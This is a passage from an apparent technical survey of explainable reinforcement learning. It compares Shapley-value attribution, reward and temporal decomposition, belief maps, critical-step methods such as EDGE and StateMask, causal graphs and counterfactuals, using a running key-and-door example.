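Beechey and colleagues nevertheless prefer this approach. Filling in features independently can create states that never occur, such as a blue-walled room without a key, and they argue that the policy's output in an impossible state can't be interpreted. They accept that giving no credit to an unused feature seems desirable, but think it matters less in practice because most neural networks use every input to some degree. They cite other researchers who prefer independent filling because it gives unused features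 no credit.

The developer at the fork should fill in the features independently, because the developer needs to know what the agent would do in a blue-walled room without a key. The case for using matching states is stronger when filling in features independently creates combinations that make no physical sense, such as a game screen with half a ball.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra feature. Beechey and colleagues calculated them for Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states, and describe this as close to the feasible limit. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to predict the agent's action probabilities when some features are hidden. It learns the average probabilities over all states that match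 the visible features, because the exact ones can't be recovered. A second network then learns to predict the Shapley values. Producing many explanations this way takes less computation, but their accuracy depends on how well both networks have learned.

### Scoring the explanations

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods of this kind using four measures of fidelity and one of stability. Fidelity is how well a ranking of features matches their effect on the policy's output.

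| Measure | What it tests | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | How often the action stays the same when the most important features are replaced with a value such as zero | Lower |
| AUM | The same for the least important features | Higher |
| PGI | How much the output changes after adding a little noise to the most important features | Higher |
| PGU | The same for the least important features | Lower |
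| RIS | The largest relative change in the explanation compared with a small relative change in the input | Lower |

The blurring method and SARFA mostly scored worse than methods based on Shapley values or on the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to each input. In a lunar landing game, for example, masking the features that these two methods ranked highest left the action unchanged 38% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for four of the other methods. But the two came close to the best PGI score in a basketball game with 520 features.

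The researchers' own method, TabularSHAP, had the best result in seven of the eight comparisons on AIM and AUM for non-image inputs. It calculates Shapley values for a stand-in policy made of decision trees, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the method describes how the original network works. The researchers also ranked the features of each explanation in two ways and reported whichever gave the better result.

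Replacing a feature with zero doesn't always remove information. If the input records a key as 1 and no key as 0, zero means there is no key. The masking tests also change the key while leaving the blue wall in view, which treats the features as independent. They would therefore penalise an explanation of the wall-following network that ranked the key first, even if the key was a good predictor of the network's choices. A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful, since one that never changed would be perfectly stable.

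### What the present input leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful map of the fork would not show what going LEFT is for. Suppose an agent reads the key correctly, but the rewards in rooms with a key are changed so that picking up the key gives a reward of 6.39 and ends the episode. The Q-values at the fork stay the same. The agent could have exactly the same network as one trained to reach the door, and therefore the same map at the fork, even though its reward comes on the second move and the reward for reaching the door comes on the fifth, after a possible burn.

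## Showing which future rewards the agent expects

A single Q-value, such as the 5.751 for LEFT, does not show which rewards the agent expects or when it expects them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing game, where Q-values may not show whether a car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

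After training, nobody can reliably work out from the Q-value which future rewards the agent expects. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves this with a small task in which two routes both end in a reward of 2, so the value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent has learned to take. Running the agent in a simulator shows what it does, which may differ from what it learned to expect. Most methods in this area therefore change the training so that the agent learns each part of the Q-value separately.

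### Splitting the total by kind of reward

Reward decomposition begins with the designers dividing the reward into types that mean something to people. At the fork, these could be the coin, the tile and the door. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type, and the ordinary Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q_coin(s, a) + Q_tile(s, a) + Q_door(s, a)

The agent still takes the action with the highest total. For the parts to add up to a forecast of one future, they must all assume the same later actions. After each step, Juozapaitis and colleagues' method finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the new state s′, then uses that action to update every type c:

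Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Here r_c is the reward of type c the agent has just received. Adding the updates for all the types gives the ordinary Q-learning rule. The researchers prove that each part converges to its correct value for the best policy if the agent keeps its estimates in a table and meets the usual conditions for Q-learning, such as trying every action often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in a small grid world the network's estimates came very close to the true values.

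An earlier method, HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture), updates its estimate for each reward type using the next action that is best for that type alone. At the fork, in front of the hot tile, the best plan for avoiding burns is to wait forever, while the best plan for reaching the door is to go forward. HRA combines the two plans in its estimate for WAIT, adding 0 for the tile and 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 for the door. FORWARD is worth only −1 + 8.1 = 7.1. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice at the next step, and never reaches the door.

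Juozapaitis and colleagues found a similar fault in their grid world. An HRA agent stopped next to the treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Its separate Q-values showed that it did this because it expected to collect the treasure and some gold later, although its actual policy collected neither.

### Comparing two actions

To explain why the agent prefers one action, the method subtracts the other action's Q-value for each type and displays the differences as bars. For LEFT against RIGHT in a room with a key, they are:

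| Reward type | LEFT | RIGHT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 6.561 | 0 | +6.561 |
| Tile | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Coin | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 5.751 | 1 | +4.751 |

A task with many reward types would produce too many bars to read easily. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons that settle the comparison:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the preferred action. At the fork, this gives 0.81 + 1 = 1.81.
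2. Find the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than this. The door is enough by itself.
3. Remove the smallest advantage from that set and add up the rest. Removing the door leaves 0.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than this remainder, preferring larger ones. Either disadvantage exceeds 0, so the rule picks the coin.

The result is "the door outweighs the coin". Step 4 shows why the agent's preference depends on every advantage in the set, because without the door, the agent would prefer the coin.

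This correctly accounts for the agent's preference but leaves out the tile. A supervisor who minds burns more than the designers did would also need to see the tile's bar. Even the full set of bars doesn't show that −0.81 stands for a 50% chance of −2, since a guaranteed penalty of 1 on the same move would produce the same bar.

### Whether the bars help people identify priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested reward bars in two online experiments, one with a car on a highway (127 participants after screening) and one with Ms. Pac-Man (159). For each game, they trained agents with different priorities. One car, for example, got a reward of 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane.

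Participants saw moments from each agent's play, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, a method for finding states where the choice of action matters most. Two of the four groups saw these moments as video clips, and the other two saw still images with reward bars. All participants then compared the reward types in pairs and said which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent.

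The bars improved people's answers in both experiments, even though the groups with bars had no video. HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than randomly chosen clips only in Ms. Pac-Man, and combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars was not significantly better overall than showing bars for random moments. The combination may have helped when priorities were close. For the car that earned 8 for speed and 5 for changing lanes, the average success rates were:

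| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS moments |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips | 18% | 26% |
| Still images with bars | 44% | 55% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap, so the difference between 44% and 55% could easily be chance. Despite the advantage of the bars, people rated their confidence and satisfaction no higher with bars than with HIGHLIGHTS clips.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well, because its questions were about priorities, which the bars display almost directly. The experiments did not test whether people could predict an agent's next action or notice its mistakes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports an earlier study that combined reward bars with saliency maps.

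The agents in Septon and colleagues' experiments also learned with HRA. The bars therefore show the numbers that the agent added up to choose its action, but these may not match the rewards it later collects. For the HRA agent in front of the hot tile, the door's bar would show 7.29 for waiting. This bar faithfully explains why the agent waits, but a user who read it as a prediction would expect the door to open.

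### Splitting the total by time step

Reward bars don't show when the rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly down to collect four coins, one after another, each worth 1, or fly up to a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the coins are worth 3.52 and the chest 3.26. The drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner than the chest.

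Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, changes the network so that it produces N + 1 numbers for each action. The first N are the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each of the next N steps, and the last is the total of everything after that. The agent adds them up to choose an action. Writing q₀ for the reward at the current step, q₁ for the reward one step later and so on, the training targets are:

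- q₀(s, a): the reward r that the agent has just received
- qᵢ(s, a), for i from 1 to N − 1: γ qᵢ₋₁(s′, a⁺)
- the remainder: γ times the sum of q_N₋₁(s′, a⁺) and the remainder predicted in s′

As before, a⁺ is the action with the highest total in the next state. Each update takes the forecast from that state, shifts it one step later, discounts it and puts the actual reward at the front.

Suppose N is 5 and the agent has just gone LEFT. Its forecast for the next move, which picks up the key, is 0, −0.9, 0, 7.29, 0. Shifting these values one step later and multiplying them by 0.9 gives 0, 0, −0.81, 0, 6.561 as the forecast for LEFT, which adds up to 5.751. Removing the discount gives the expected rewards: 0, 0, −1, 0, 10.

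The researchers also tried training the network on the total alone, but it did not learn the correct sequence, which is unsurprising because many sequences have the same total. For long tasks, the researchers let each number cover several steps. If each number covered two steps, the forecast for LEFT would begin 0, −0.81, 6.561, and the user could no longer tell whether the burn comes on the third move or the fourth.

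### What the change costs

Towers and colleagues trained modified copies of agents that could already play Atari games. Each copy learned first from a million recorded steps and then from four million steps of play, with the original agent as its teacher. Training took about seven hours on one graphics processor and ran at 248 steps per second, about 10% slower than the ordinary method's 274.

| Game | Original agent's score | Modified agent's score |
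|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from one training run per game with N = 25, so they show only that the change need not harm play, not that it improves play. The copy is also a different agent from the original, and although their Q-values were close, those values are only totals. A customer who wants an explanation of the original agent would also need to know how often the two agents choose the same action.

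In the published examples, rewards are either 0 or 1, so each forecast is also the agent's estimated probability of getting a reward at that step. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot an alien. The first two rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while the fourth was spread over about ten steps. The Seaquest example compares firing with doing nothing. The agent expected a reward sooner if it fired and slightly later if it did nothing, and after that the two forecasts were much the same. A developer could see from these forecasts that waiting only delayed the reward, which the difference in Q-values between the two actions would not have shown.

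### What the sequence adds at the fork

Combining the two methods would give the supervisor a fuller picture. Towers and colleagues suggest this as future work. For LEFT, the combined forecast would be:

| Reward type | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6.561 |
| Tile | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| All rewards | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 5.751 |

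Reward decomposition provides only the last column, while Temporal Reward Decomposition provides only the last row. A supervisor who is in a hurry can use that row, but not the bars, to calculate what LEFT is worth. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 0.5² × (−1) + 0.5⁴ × 10 = 0.375, so the supervisor should order the agent to take the coin.

The sequence still doesn't show what causes the −1 or that it is an average. Averaging can hide differences in timing too. If the agent is equally likely to open the door on the fifth or sixth move, the forecast would show 5 for each, although no real episode gives a reward of 5. Towers and colleagues propose predicting a probability distribution for each step, which would deal with both kinds of averaging.

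### Maps of expected states

People may find it easier to judge a forecast of events than a forecast of rewards. Ruggeri and colleagues explain an action by showing the outcomes the agent can expect at each future time step. In the earlier paper that proved the limits of a finished Q-value, Yau and colleagues use a "belief map" to record which states the agent expects to visit.

The map H(s, a) has one entry for every combination of state and action. Each entry is the expected number of times that the agent will use that combination after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The agent updates it alongside its Q-values:

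H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. For LEFT at the fork, the finished map has the entries 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561 for the five moves. Multiplying each entry by the average reward for that move gives −0.81 for the tile and 6.561 for the door, which again add up to 5.751. Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-values agree throughout training if both start at zero and the agent stores them in tables.

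The map includes the key, which a sequence of rewards leaves out because picking it up earns nothing. It can also show chance events if the designers represent the outcomes as separate states. For a blackjack agent, the researchers added states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. Separate states for a cool tile and a burn would show the supervisor that the two are equally likely. However, each entry combines the probability of a visit with its timing, so 0.6561 could mean a certain visit after four moves or a 65.61% chance of an immediate one.

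Subtracting one map from another shows how two actions differ. In a game where a taxi has to collect a passenger, this revealed that the agent had learned two equally good routes. The method works best in small tasks like this one, because a map needs an entry for every state or group of states. A neural network can learn an approximate map, but the proof no longer holds. For larger problems, the researchers suggest mapping higher-level concepts, such as a trapped piece in chess.

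### Clips of similar situations

Dataset Similarity Explanation searches recordings of the agent's training for a situation similar to its current one and plays a video of what followed (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*). The method uses recordings, so the agent doesn't need retraining. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) presents it as a way to explain agents that have already finished training. Temporal Reward Decomposition requires a modified agent, and its plots of expected rewards are for people with a strong understanding of reinforcement learning. In the user evaluation, people identified an agent's goal more often from these videos than from a written summary and plot of its expected rewards.

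At the fork, a clip might show the agent entering another room with a key, crossing the tile and opening the door. The clip is easy to follow but shows only one possible future. If the tile stayed cool in that recording, the supervisor would learn nothing about burns. A clip from early in training could also show behaviour the agent has since abandoned.

Whether a clip predicts the outcome correctly also depends on how the method measures similarity. Suppose the agent is in a blue-walled room without a key. If the measure is based mainly on wall color, the method may play a clip from a blue-walled room with a key, in which the door opens. The clip would show something that did happen but wrongly predict what will happen in the present room. It also can't show what the agent expects, because it doesn't come from the agent's Q-values.

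### When the forecast is wrong

The main objection to explaining an agent by its expected rewards or states is that the forecast may be wrong. The forecast also doesn't show which part of the input produced it. Yau and colleagues say they are not trying to explain the internal computations behind a Q-value. They also warn that with neural networks, a faulty map could lead someone to misjudge an agent's intention and make a harmful correction.

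A visibly wrong forecast can be very useful to a developer, though. In one of Yau and colleagues' examples, a blackjack agent had learned from a small, fixed set of experiences and stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it expected to go bust more often than a well-trained agent did. A map corrected to show the true odds would have hidden why the agent stopped early.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found a less obvious fault in an agent that had to land a spacecraft. It gave large positive estimates for some reward types that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced this to the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. It produced small positive estimates early in training, and later updates amplified them. The problem could have gone unnoticed in a single Q-value, because the total can be positive when landing safely earns 100.

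A correct forecast can also help with debugging. Another version of the agent landed safely, but its explanations near the landing pad featured the extra rewards that designers had added to guide its learning. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence on its choices. The developers learned from this that the agent was mostly pursuing the added rewards. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends this kind of debugging to actor-critic methods, which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. The forecast comes from the second network, so it may not explain the first network's choices.

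The debugging argument depends on someone noticing the error. If the network's forecast at the fork is based on the wall colour, it will predict +10 on the fifth move in a blue-walled room without a key. A developer who knows that the door needs a key can see the mistake immediately, but a user who doesn't know this may find the forecast reassuring. Nobody could see the fault in the training rooms, because the forecast is correct there.

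Forecasts are easier to check than many other explanations. A developer can run the policy repeatedly from the same state and compare the average reward at each step with the prediction. This tests whether the forecast is accurate, but a forecast can faithfully show what the agent expects and still be inaccurate. If the agent is badly trained, like the one that values LEFT at 0.4, a faithful forecast should fail the test because the agent's expectations are wrong.

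A developer can combine these methods with saliency maps to find out which input produced the forecast. Towers and colleagues (2024) made separate maps for individual expected rewards in Breakout. The ball mattered most for the reward at the next step, while the bricks mattered more than the ball for a reward 40 steps away. At the fork, the developer could check whether the +10 forecast for the fifth move depends on the key or on the wall colour.

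Even then, the forecast wouldn't show which moves earn the reward. Picking up the key and walking through the empty fourth step both have an expected reward of 0, but only picking up the key makes the door give a reward of 10 instead of none.

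## Tracing a late reward back to the steps that earned it

One way to find out which of the five moves earned the +10 is to track how much each step changes a prediction of the final return. Another is to replace the agent's actions with random ones and see where this lowers the return most. Researchers have also built causal models that link actions to later rewards. These approaches can disagree about the same episode. The key in this example is a good way to test them, because the door can't open without it.

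### Crediting changes in the predicted return

Return redistribution moves a late reward back to earlier steps. A well-known version comes from *RUDDER* (2018), which uses it to help agents learn. As *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the method, a recurrent network, which reads an episode one step at a time, learns to predict the return. The method then divides the predicted return among the steps. A natural way to do this is to credit each step with the change in the prediction:

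cₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the predicted return after step t, and g₀ is the prediction before the first move. The starting prediction and the credits add up to the final prediction, which should match the actual return.

Suppose the network has learned from a policy that picks LEFT half the time and always goes FORWARD in the passage. In a room with a key, LEFT leads to an average return of 9 and RIGHT to 1, ignoring the discount. The prediction therefore starts at 5, the average of the two.

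| Step | Prediction afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | 5 | |
| LEFT | 9 | +4 |
| Picks up the key | 9 | 0 |
| Crosses the hot tile | 8 if it burns, 10 if it stays cool | −1 or +1 |
| Nothing | No change | 0 |
| Opens the door | No change | 0 |

The door earns no credit because the prediction already includes the +10 by the time the agent gets there. The credit for the tile reflects luck, since the agent does the same thing whether or not it burns.

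The 4 for LEFT measures how much better LEFT is than the comparison policy's average result at the fork. If the network learns from a policy that always goes LEFT, the prediction starts at 9 and LEFT gets a credit of 0. Both figures are correct, but they compare LEFT with different policies. A developer who trains the network on recordings of the finished agent could conclude that the most important decision in the episode didn't matter.

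The key earns no credit for a similar reason, because the comparison policy picks it up on every trip into the passage. If that policy instead stopped for good in front of the key on half of those trips, the prediction would start at 2.75 and rise to 4.5 after LEFT and 9 after the key, so the key would earn more credit than LEFT. The key could also earn credit if the network's input at the fork didn't distinguish the two kinds of room. If the agent always went LEFT, the prediction would then start at 4, the average of 9 and −1, and rise to 9 when the key appeared. This increase of 5 would come from information about the room rather than from a good decision by the agent.

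A redistribution can also be useful for learning without being a good explanation. In a comparison in *RUDDER*, increasing the delay from 10 steps to 35 made Q-learning almost six times slower, while RUDDER took about as long as before. One later method, IRCR, instead spreads the return evenly, so an episode at the fork with a cool tile would give each of the five moves a credit of 2, including the empty fourth. This can still help an agent learn, because the moves in successful episodes get more credit on average, but the user can't tell from equal credits which moves mattered.

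### Looking for critical steps

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also predicts the final reward from recorded episodes. Its model uses a Gaussian process to capture how steps resemble each other within and across episodes. The prediction is a weighted sum over the steps, and the weights show how important each step is. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode. The method doesn't need the agent's Q-values or its network, but it can only learn from variation in the recordings. If the agent always goes LEFT in rooms with a key, the recordings don't show what would have happened otherwise.

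Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, get that variation by interfering with the agent. They train a second network, the mask, to decide in each state whether to leave the agent's action alone or replace it with a random one. The mask should replace as many actions as it can while keeping the return about the same:

minimise | η(π) − η(π̄) |

Here η(π̄) is the original agent's expected return and η(π) is its expected return with the mask. A mask that never replaced anything would meet this objective perfectly, so the training adds a bonus for replacing actions. It works as follows:

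1. Run the original agent many times to estimate its expected return.
2. Run the agent with the current mask.
3. Adjust the mask so that the return moves closer to the original and the mask replaces more actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mask settles.
5. Rank the states by how likely the mask is to replace the action there. The states where it is least likely to do so are the critical ones.

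The return can end up too high as well as too low, because random actions sometimes improve a poor agent. Switching between raising and lowering the return might make the mask keep swinging forever. Cheng and colleagues therefore derive an update that limits each change to the mask and is meant to keep the gap from growing.

### Randomising the marked steps

Guo and colleagues also introduced a test for such explanations, which Cheng and colleagues reuse:

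1. Take the steps that the explanation ranks highest and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Take random actions until the run ends.
4. Let the agent finish the episode and compare its final reward with the original.

Replaying the episode is necessary because the rest of the recording no longer applies once an action changes. Guo and colleagues then calculate

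score = log(l / T) − log(|d| / d_max)

where l is the length of the run, T the length of the episode, d the change in reward and d_max the largest possible change. A low score is good, because it means that a short run had a large effect. Cheng and colleagues describe a higher score as better, so a reader has to check the direction before comparing the two papers' charts.

At the fork, randomising the choice between LEFT and RIGHT lowers the expected return from 9 to 5. In the passage, random choices between FORWARD and WAIT only delay the agent. Without a time limit or a discount, its expected return stays at 9, so the test identifies nothing critical in the passage, even at the key.

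A time limit reverses this result. If the episode ends after five moves, a single WAIT stops the agent from reaching the door in time. Randomising any one move in the passage then lowers the expected return from 9 to 4, a bigger drop than randomising the move at the fork causes.

The results also depend on what counts as a random action. Cheng and colleagues' mask always replaces the agent's action with a different one. At the fork, this means going RIGHT, which lowers the return to 1. In the passage, it means waiting, and a mask that replaced every action in one of those states would keep the agent there forever. The test therefore measures how much a mistake would lower the return, given the mistakes the researchers allow, rather than what made the reward possible.

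### What the published tests found

EDGE had the best fidelity scores in all three games in Guo and colleagues' main comparison, which included RUDDER. Cheng and colleagues later found that StateMask beat EDGE and two methods based on the agent's value estimates in all ten environments they tested. The masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at worst.

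StateMask has an advantage in this test over methods that learned something else, because it learns where random actions do little harm and the test measures the harm from random actions. The main comparisons in both papers also lack a simple control, in which actions are randomised at the same number of randomly chosen steps.

Cheng and colleagues also tried two practical uses. They forced agents to act randomly at the 10% of steps each method ranked as most critical, and separately retrained agents from the start of the critical steps. The table shows the change in win rates, in percentage points.

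| Game | Random actions at EDGE's steps | Random actions at StateMask's steps | Retraining from StateMask's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −84.9 | +1.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (a runner against a blocker) | −2.6 | −35.9 | +2.4 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −35.4 | +2.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −29.9 | +0.5 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −83.0 | Not tested |

Finding the steps where an agent is vulnerable is evidently much easier than improving its play at those steps. How the methods compare also depends on the set-up. In Guo and colleagues' own version of this attack, which randomised 30 steps, EDGE lowered the win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass by 35.1 points instead of 2.6.

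Guo and colleagues had more success with a specific fault. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an opponent had learned to beat the runner by deliberately falling over, which made the runner fall too. In episodes the runner lost, EDGE gave high importance to the steps where the opponent fell. When the researchers hid the opponent from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 percentage points. Hiding it at the steps RUDDER chose raised the win rate by only 8.5 points.

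Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos with the critical steps highlighted and asked which method best matched their intuition. StateMask was the choice of 71% when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% when it was weaker. They take this as evidence that StateMask helps people understand agents, but the question measured only how plausible the explanations seemed.

StateMask may also miss pairs of important steps whose effects cancel out, and it needs a simulator wherever random actions would be dangerous. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation it needs or apply it more widely. *RICE* (2024) reports similar fidelity with much faster training, and uses the critical steps to improve the agent further. *MAGIC-MASK* extends the method to groups of agents that share information about masked states, whereas StateMask explains each agent separately. *Learning to Identify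 Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts the return from video, then masks parts of the episode to see which ones the prediction depends on.

### Opportunity chains

None of these methods captures the ordinary sense in which the agent needs the key. Psychologists call this kind of explanation an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm can enable someone to slip on ice the next day, which causes an accident. At the fork, picking up the key enables the agent to open the door, and opening the door causes the reward.

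*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds such chains from action influence models, which Madumal and colleagues had introduced earlier. An action influence model is a graph whose nodes are features of the state. Each arrow shows that one feature affects another when the agent takes a particular action. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, having barracks affects the number of soldiers if the agent trains marines. The number of soldiers affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys, and destroying them earns the reward. To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from the action's immediate effect to the reward.

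The researchers wanted to know whether people explain agents in the same way. They showed 30 participants clips of StarCraft II agents with causal explanations, simpler explanations or none. In each of eight rounds, every participant predicted an agent's next action and wrote their own explanation, giving 240 explanations. The researchers sorted the ideas in these explanations into categories. References to time, which they treat as references to future actions, were the third most common, after the agent's actions and the features of the game.

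The conclusion that people naturally think in opportunity chains is stronger than the evidence supports. Participants wrote their explanations on the same page where they had to predict the next action, which probably encouraged them to mention the future. The category counted as evidence also included any reference to time, such as doing something "right away".

The resulting method has three parts. The action influence model provides the chain from an action to its reward. A decision tree trained on the agent's recorded choices shows which features a choice depended on, and the explanation keeps only those that also appear in the chain. A recurrent network predicts the later action that the current one enables. The researchers added the tree because the equations in an action influence model describe the environment, so they can show why an action is a good idea but not why the agent chose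 it. However, the tree only approximates the policy. It predicted the agent's action correctly 97% of the time in StarCraft II, but 68% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker.

The researchers tested the explanations on 90 people in three StarCraft II scenarios. Each participant saw a different type of explanation in each scenario and then answered four questions about it. The table shows the share of correct answers.

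| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Causal chain with enabled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50–53% (the paper gives both figures) | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The full explanations were significantly better than none in every scenario, but significantly better than the plain causal chain only in the building task. In that task, participants chose their own next action to help the agent, whereas in the other two scenarios they predicted the agent's next action. The goal was to put up a series of structures that led to a special unit, so knowing what each step enabled unsurprisingly helped. The result supports opportunity chains for people who work alongside an agent, but is weaker evidence on whether they help anyone predict its actions.

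The researchers drew all the causal graphs by hand, which they acknowledge may not be feasible in larger tasks. They didn't test the arrows by intervening in the game.

### Learning a cause by disturbing the agent

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, rely on interventions from the start. While the agent is running, they add a small random shift to each of its actions, such as slightly more or less force, and record the total reward. They then fit a model with only two nodes:

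Z → Y

Y is the total reward, and Z is a single number that summarises the states and actions of the whole episode. The method learns how to calculate Z and how each shift to an action changes it. Mainly, the simple model must respond to interventions as the full system does. Shifting the actions and then calculating Z should give about the same result as calculating Z first and then applying the corresponding shift to it.

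To keep Z readable, the researchers build it from separate contributions for each feature at each time step, which they display as a heat map. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a summary that meets the requirement exactly is unique, apart from changes of scale and starting point. Real tasks may not satisfy those assumptions.

The heat maps revealed unexpected faults. One agent that had to swing a pendulum upright earned more when the pendulum started on the right and swung clockwise, even though the task is the same in both directions. The average rewards from the two starting positions confirmed this. Another agent sometimes let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the map correctly showed that more force in the opposite direction would have prevented it. A simulated table tennis robot earned low rewards when it swung too early and when balls bounced near the net or travelled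 towards the outer edge of the table.

The random shifts are more direct evidence for the claims about actions than for those about states. The researchers never moved the ball themselves, so the finding about difficult balls relies on differences between episodes. They checked it against the positions of 400 balls the robot had missed. They didn't test whether the maps help users.

An action can't be shifted slightly from LEFT to RIGHT, so for such choices Kekić and colleagues suggest slightly changing the numbers that set the probability of each action. If this lowered the probability of LEFT from 1 to 0.9, the expected return at the fork would fall from 9 to 8.2. Without a time limit or discount, making FORWARD slightly less likely in the passage would not change the expected return, so the key would again seem unimportant.

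### Learning the graph from recorded play

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) draws the graph automatically after experts choose features that people can understand, such as the number of units of each type in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. For every ordered pair of features, it fits a model that predicts how the second feature will change, then estimates how much that change would differ if the first feature had a higher value and the others stayed the same. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates fall on the same side of zero. With 14 features, this took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard methods.

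To test the graphs, Zhang and colleagues used the features with arrows into the agent's action to predict that action. They compared the accuracy with that of two ordinary models that could use all the features:

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
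| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

These scores cover only situations where the graph had an arrow into the action. They also don't show that the arrows are causal, because a feature can predict an action without influencing it. Zhang and colleagues say the graphs stand in for the policy's behaviour but don't recover its internal reasoning.

Eight experienced strategy game players then used the graphs to predict what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS. They got all eight answers right with the graphs, and four out of eight when they had Shapley-based feature scores and could look back at earlier states. The researchers call this evidence exploratory, which is fair for such a small study. One player was confused by a graph in which two types of unit each seemed to reduce the number of the other, until the experimenter helped clarify that the agent had to choose which to produce.

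| Method | Source of the causal graph | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity chains | Researchers draw it by hand | No |
| Causal reductions | Researchers fix the two nodes and the arrow; the method learns what the cause consists of | Yes, for actions, but not for states |
| CausalXRL | Experts choose the features; the method learns the arrows from recorded play | Only in a simulated example |

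Each of these methods falls short for the developer who suspects that the agent follows the wall colour. A hand-drawn graph can correctly show that the key opens the door even if the policy ignores the key. CausalXRL assumes that its features include everything relevant, but including both the key and the wall colour wouldn't separate their effects, because they always occur together in the training rooms. Disturbing the agent's actions wouldn't separate them either.

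## Showing what would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual describes something that didn't happen, and the developer at the fork and the supervisor are both asking for one. The developer could find out whether the agent follows the wall or the key by putting a key in a grey-walled room and seeing which way the agent turns. This kind of counterfactual changes the room until the action changes. The supervisor wants to know what the agent would have got if it had gone RIGHT, which means keeping the room the same and changing the action.

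An answer to one question may not help with the other. "Going RIGHT would have earned 1" is true whichever feature the agent follows, so it can't show which feature that is. "It would have gone RIGHT if the wall had been grey" could expose the fault, but the supervisor would learn nothing from it about the coin and the door.

### Following the action not taken

To answer the supervisor, an explainer can force the other action in a simulator and record what follows. The method that van der Waa and colleagues propose also handles questions about several moves, such as why an agent went up and then right instead of right and then up:

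1. Give the actions in the user's question a bonus large enough to beat the agent's own choices.
2. Add the bonus to the agent's Q-values to get an alternative policy.
3. Simulate both policies from the current state.
4. Translate the simulated states into terms people understand, such as "next to a trap".
5. Remove the consequences that both policies share and report the rest.

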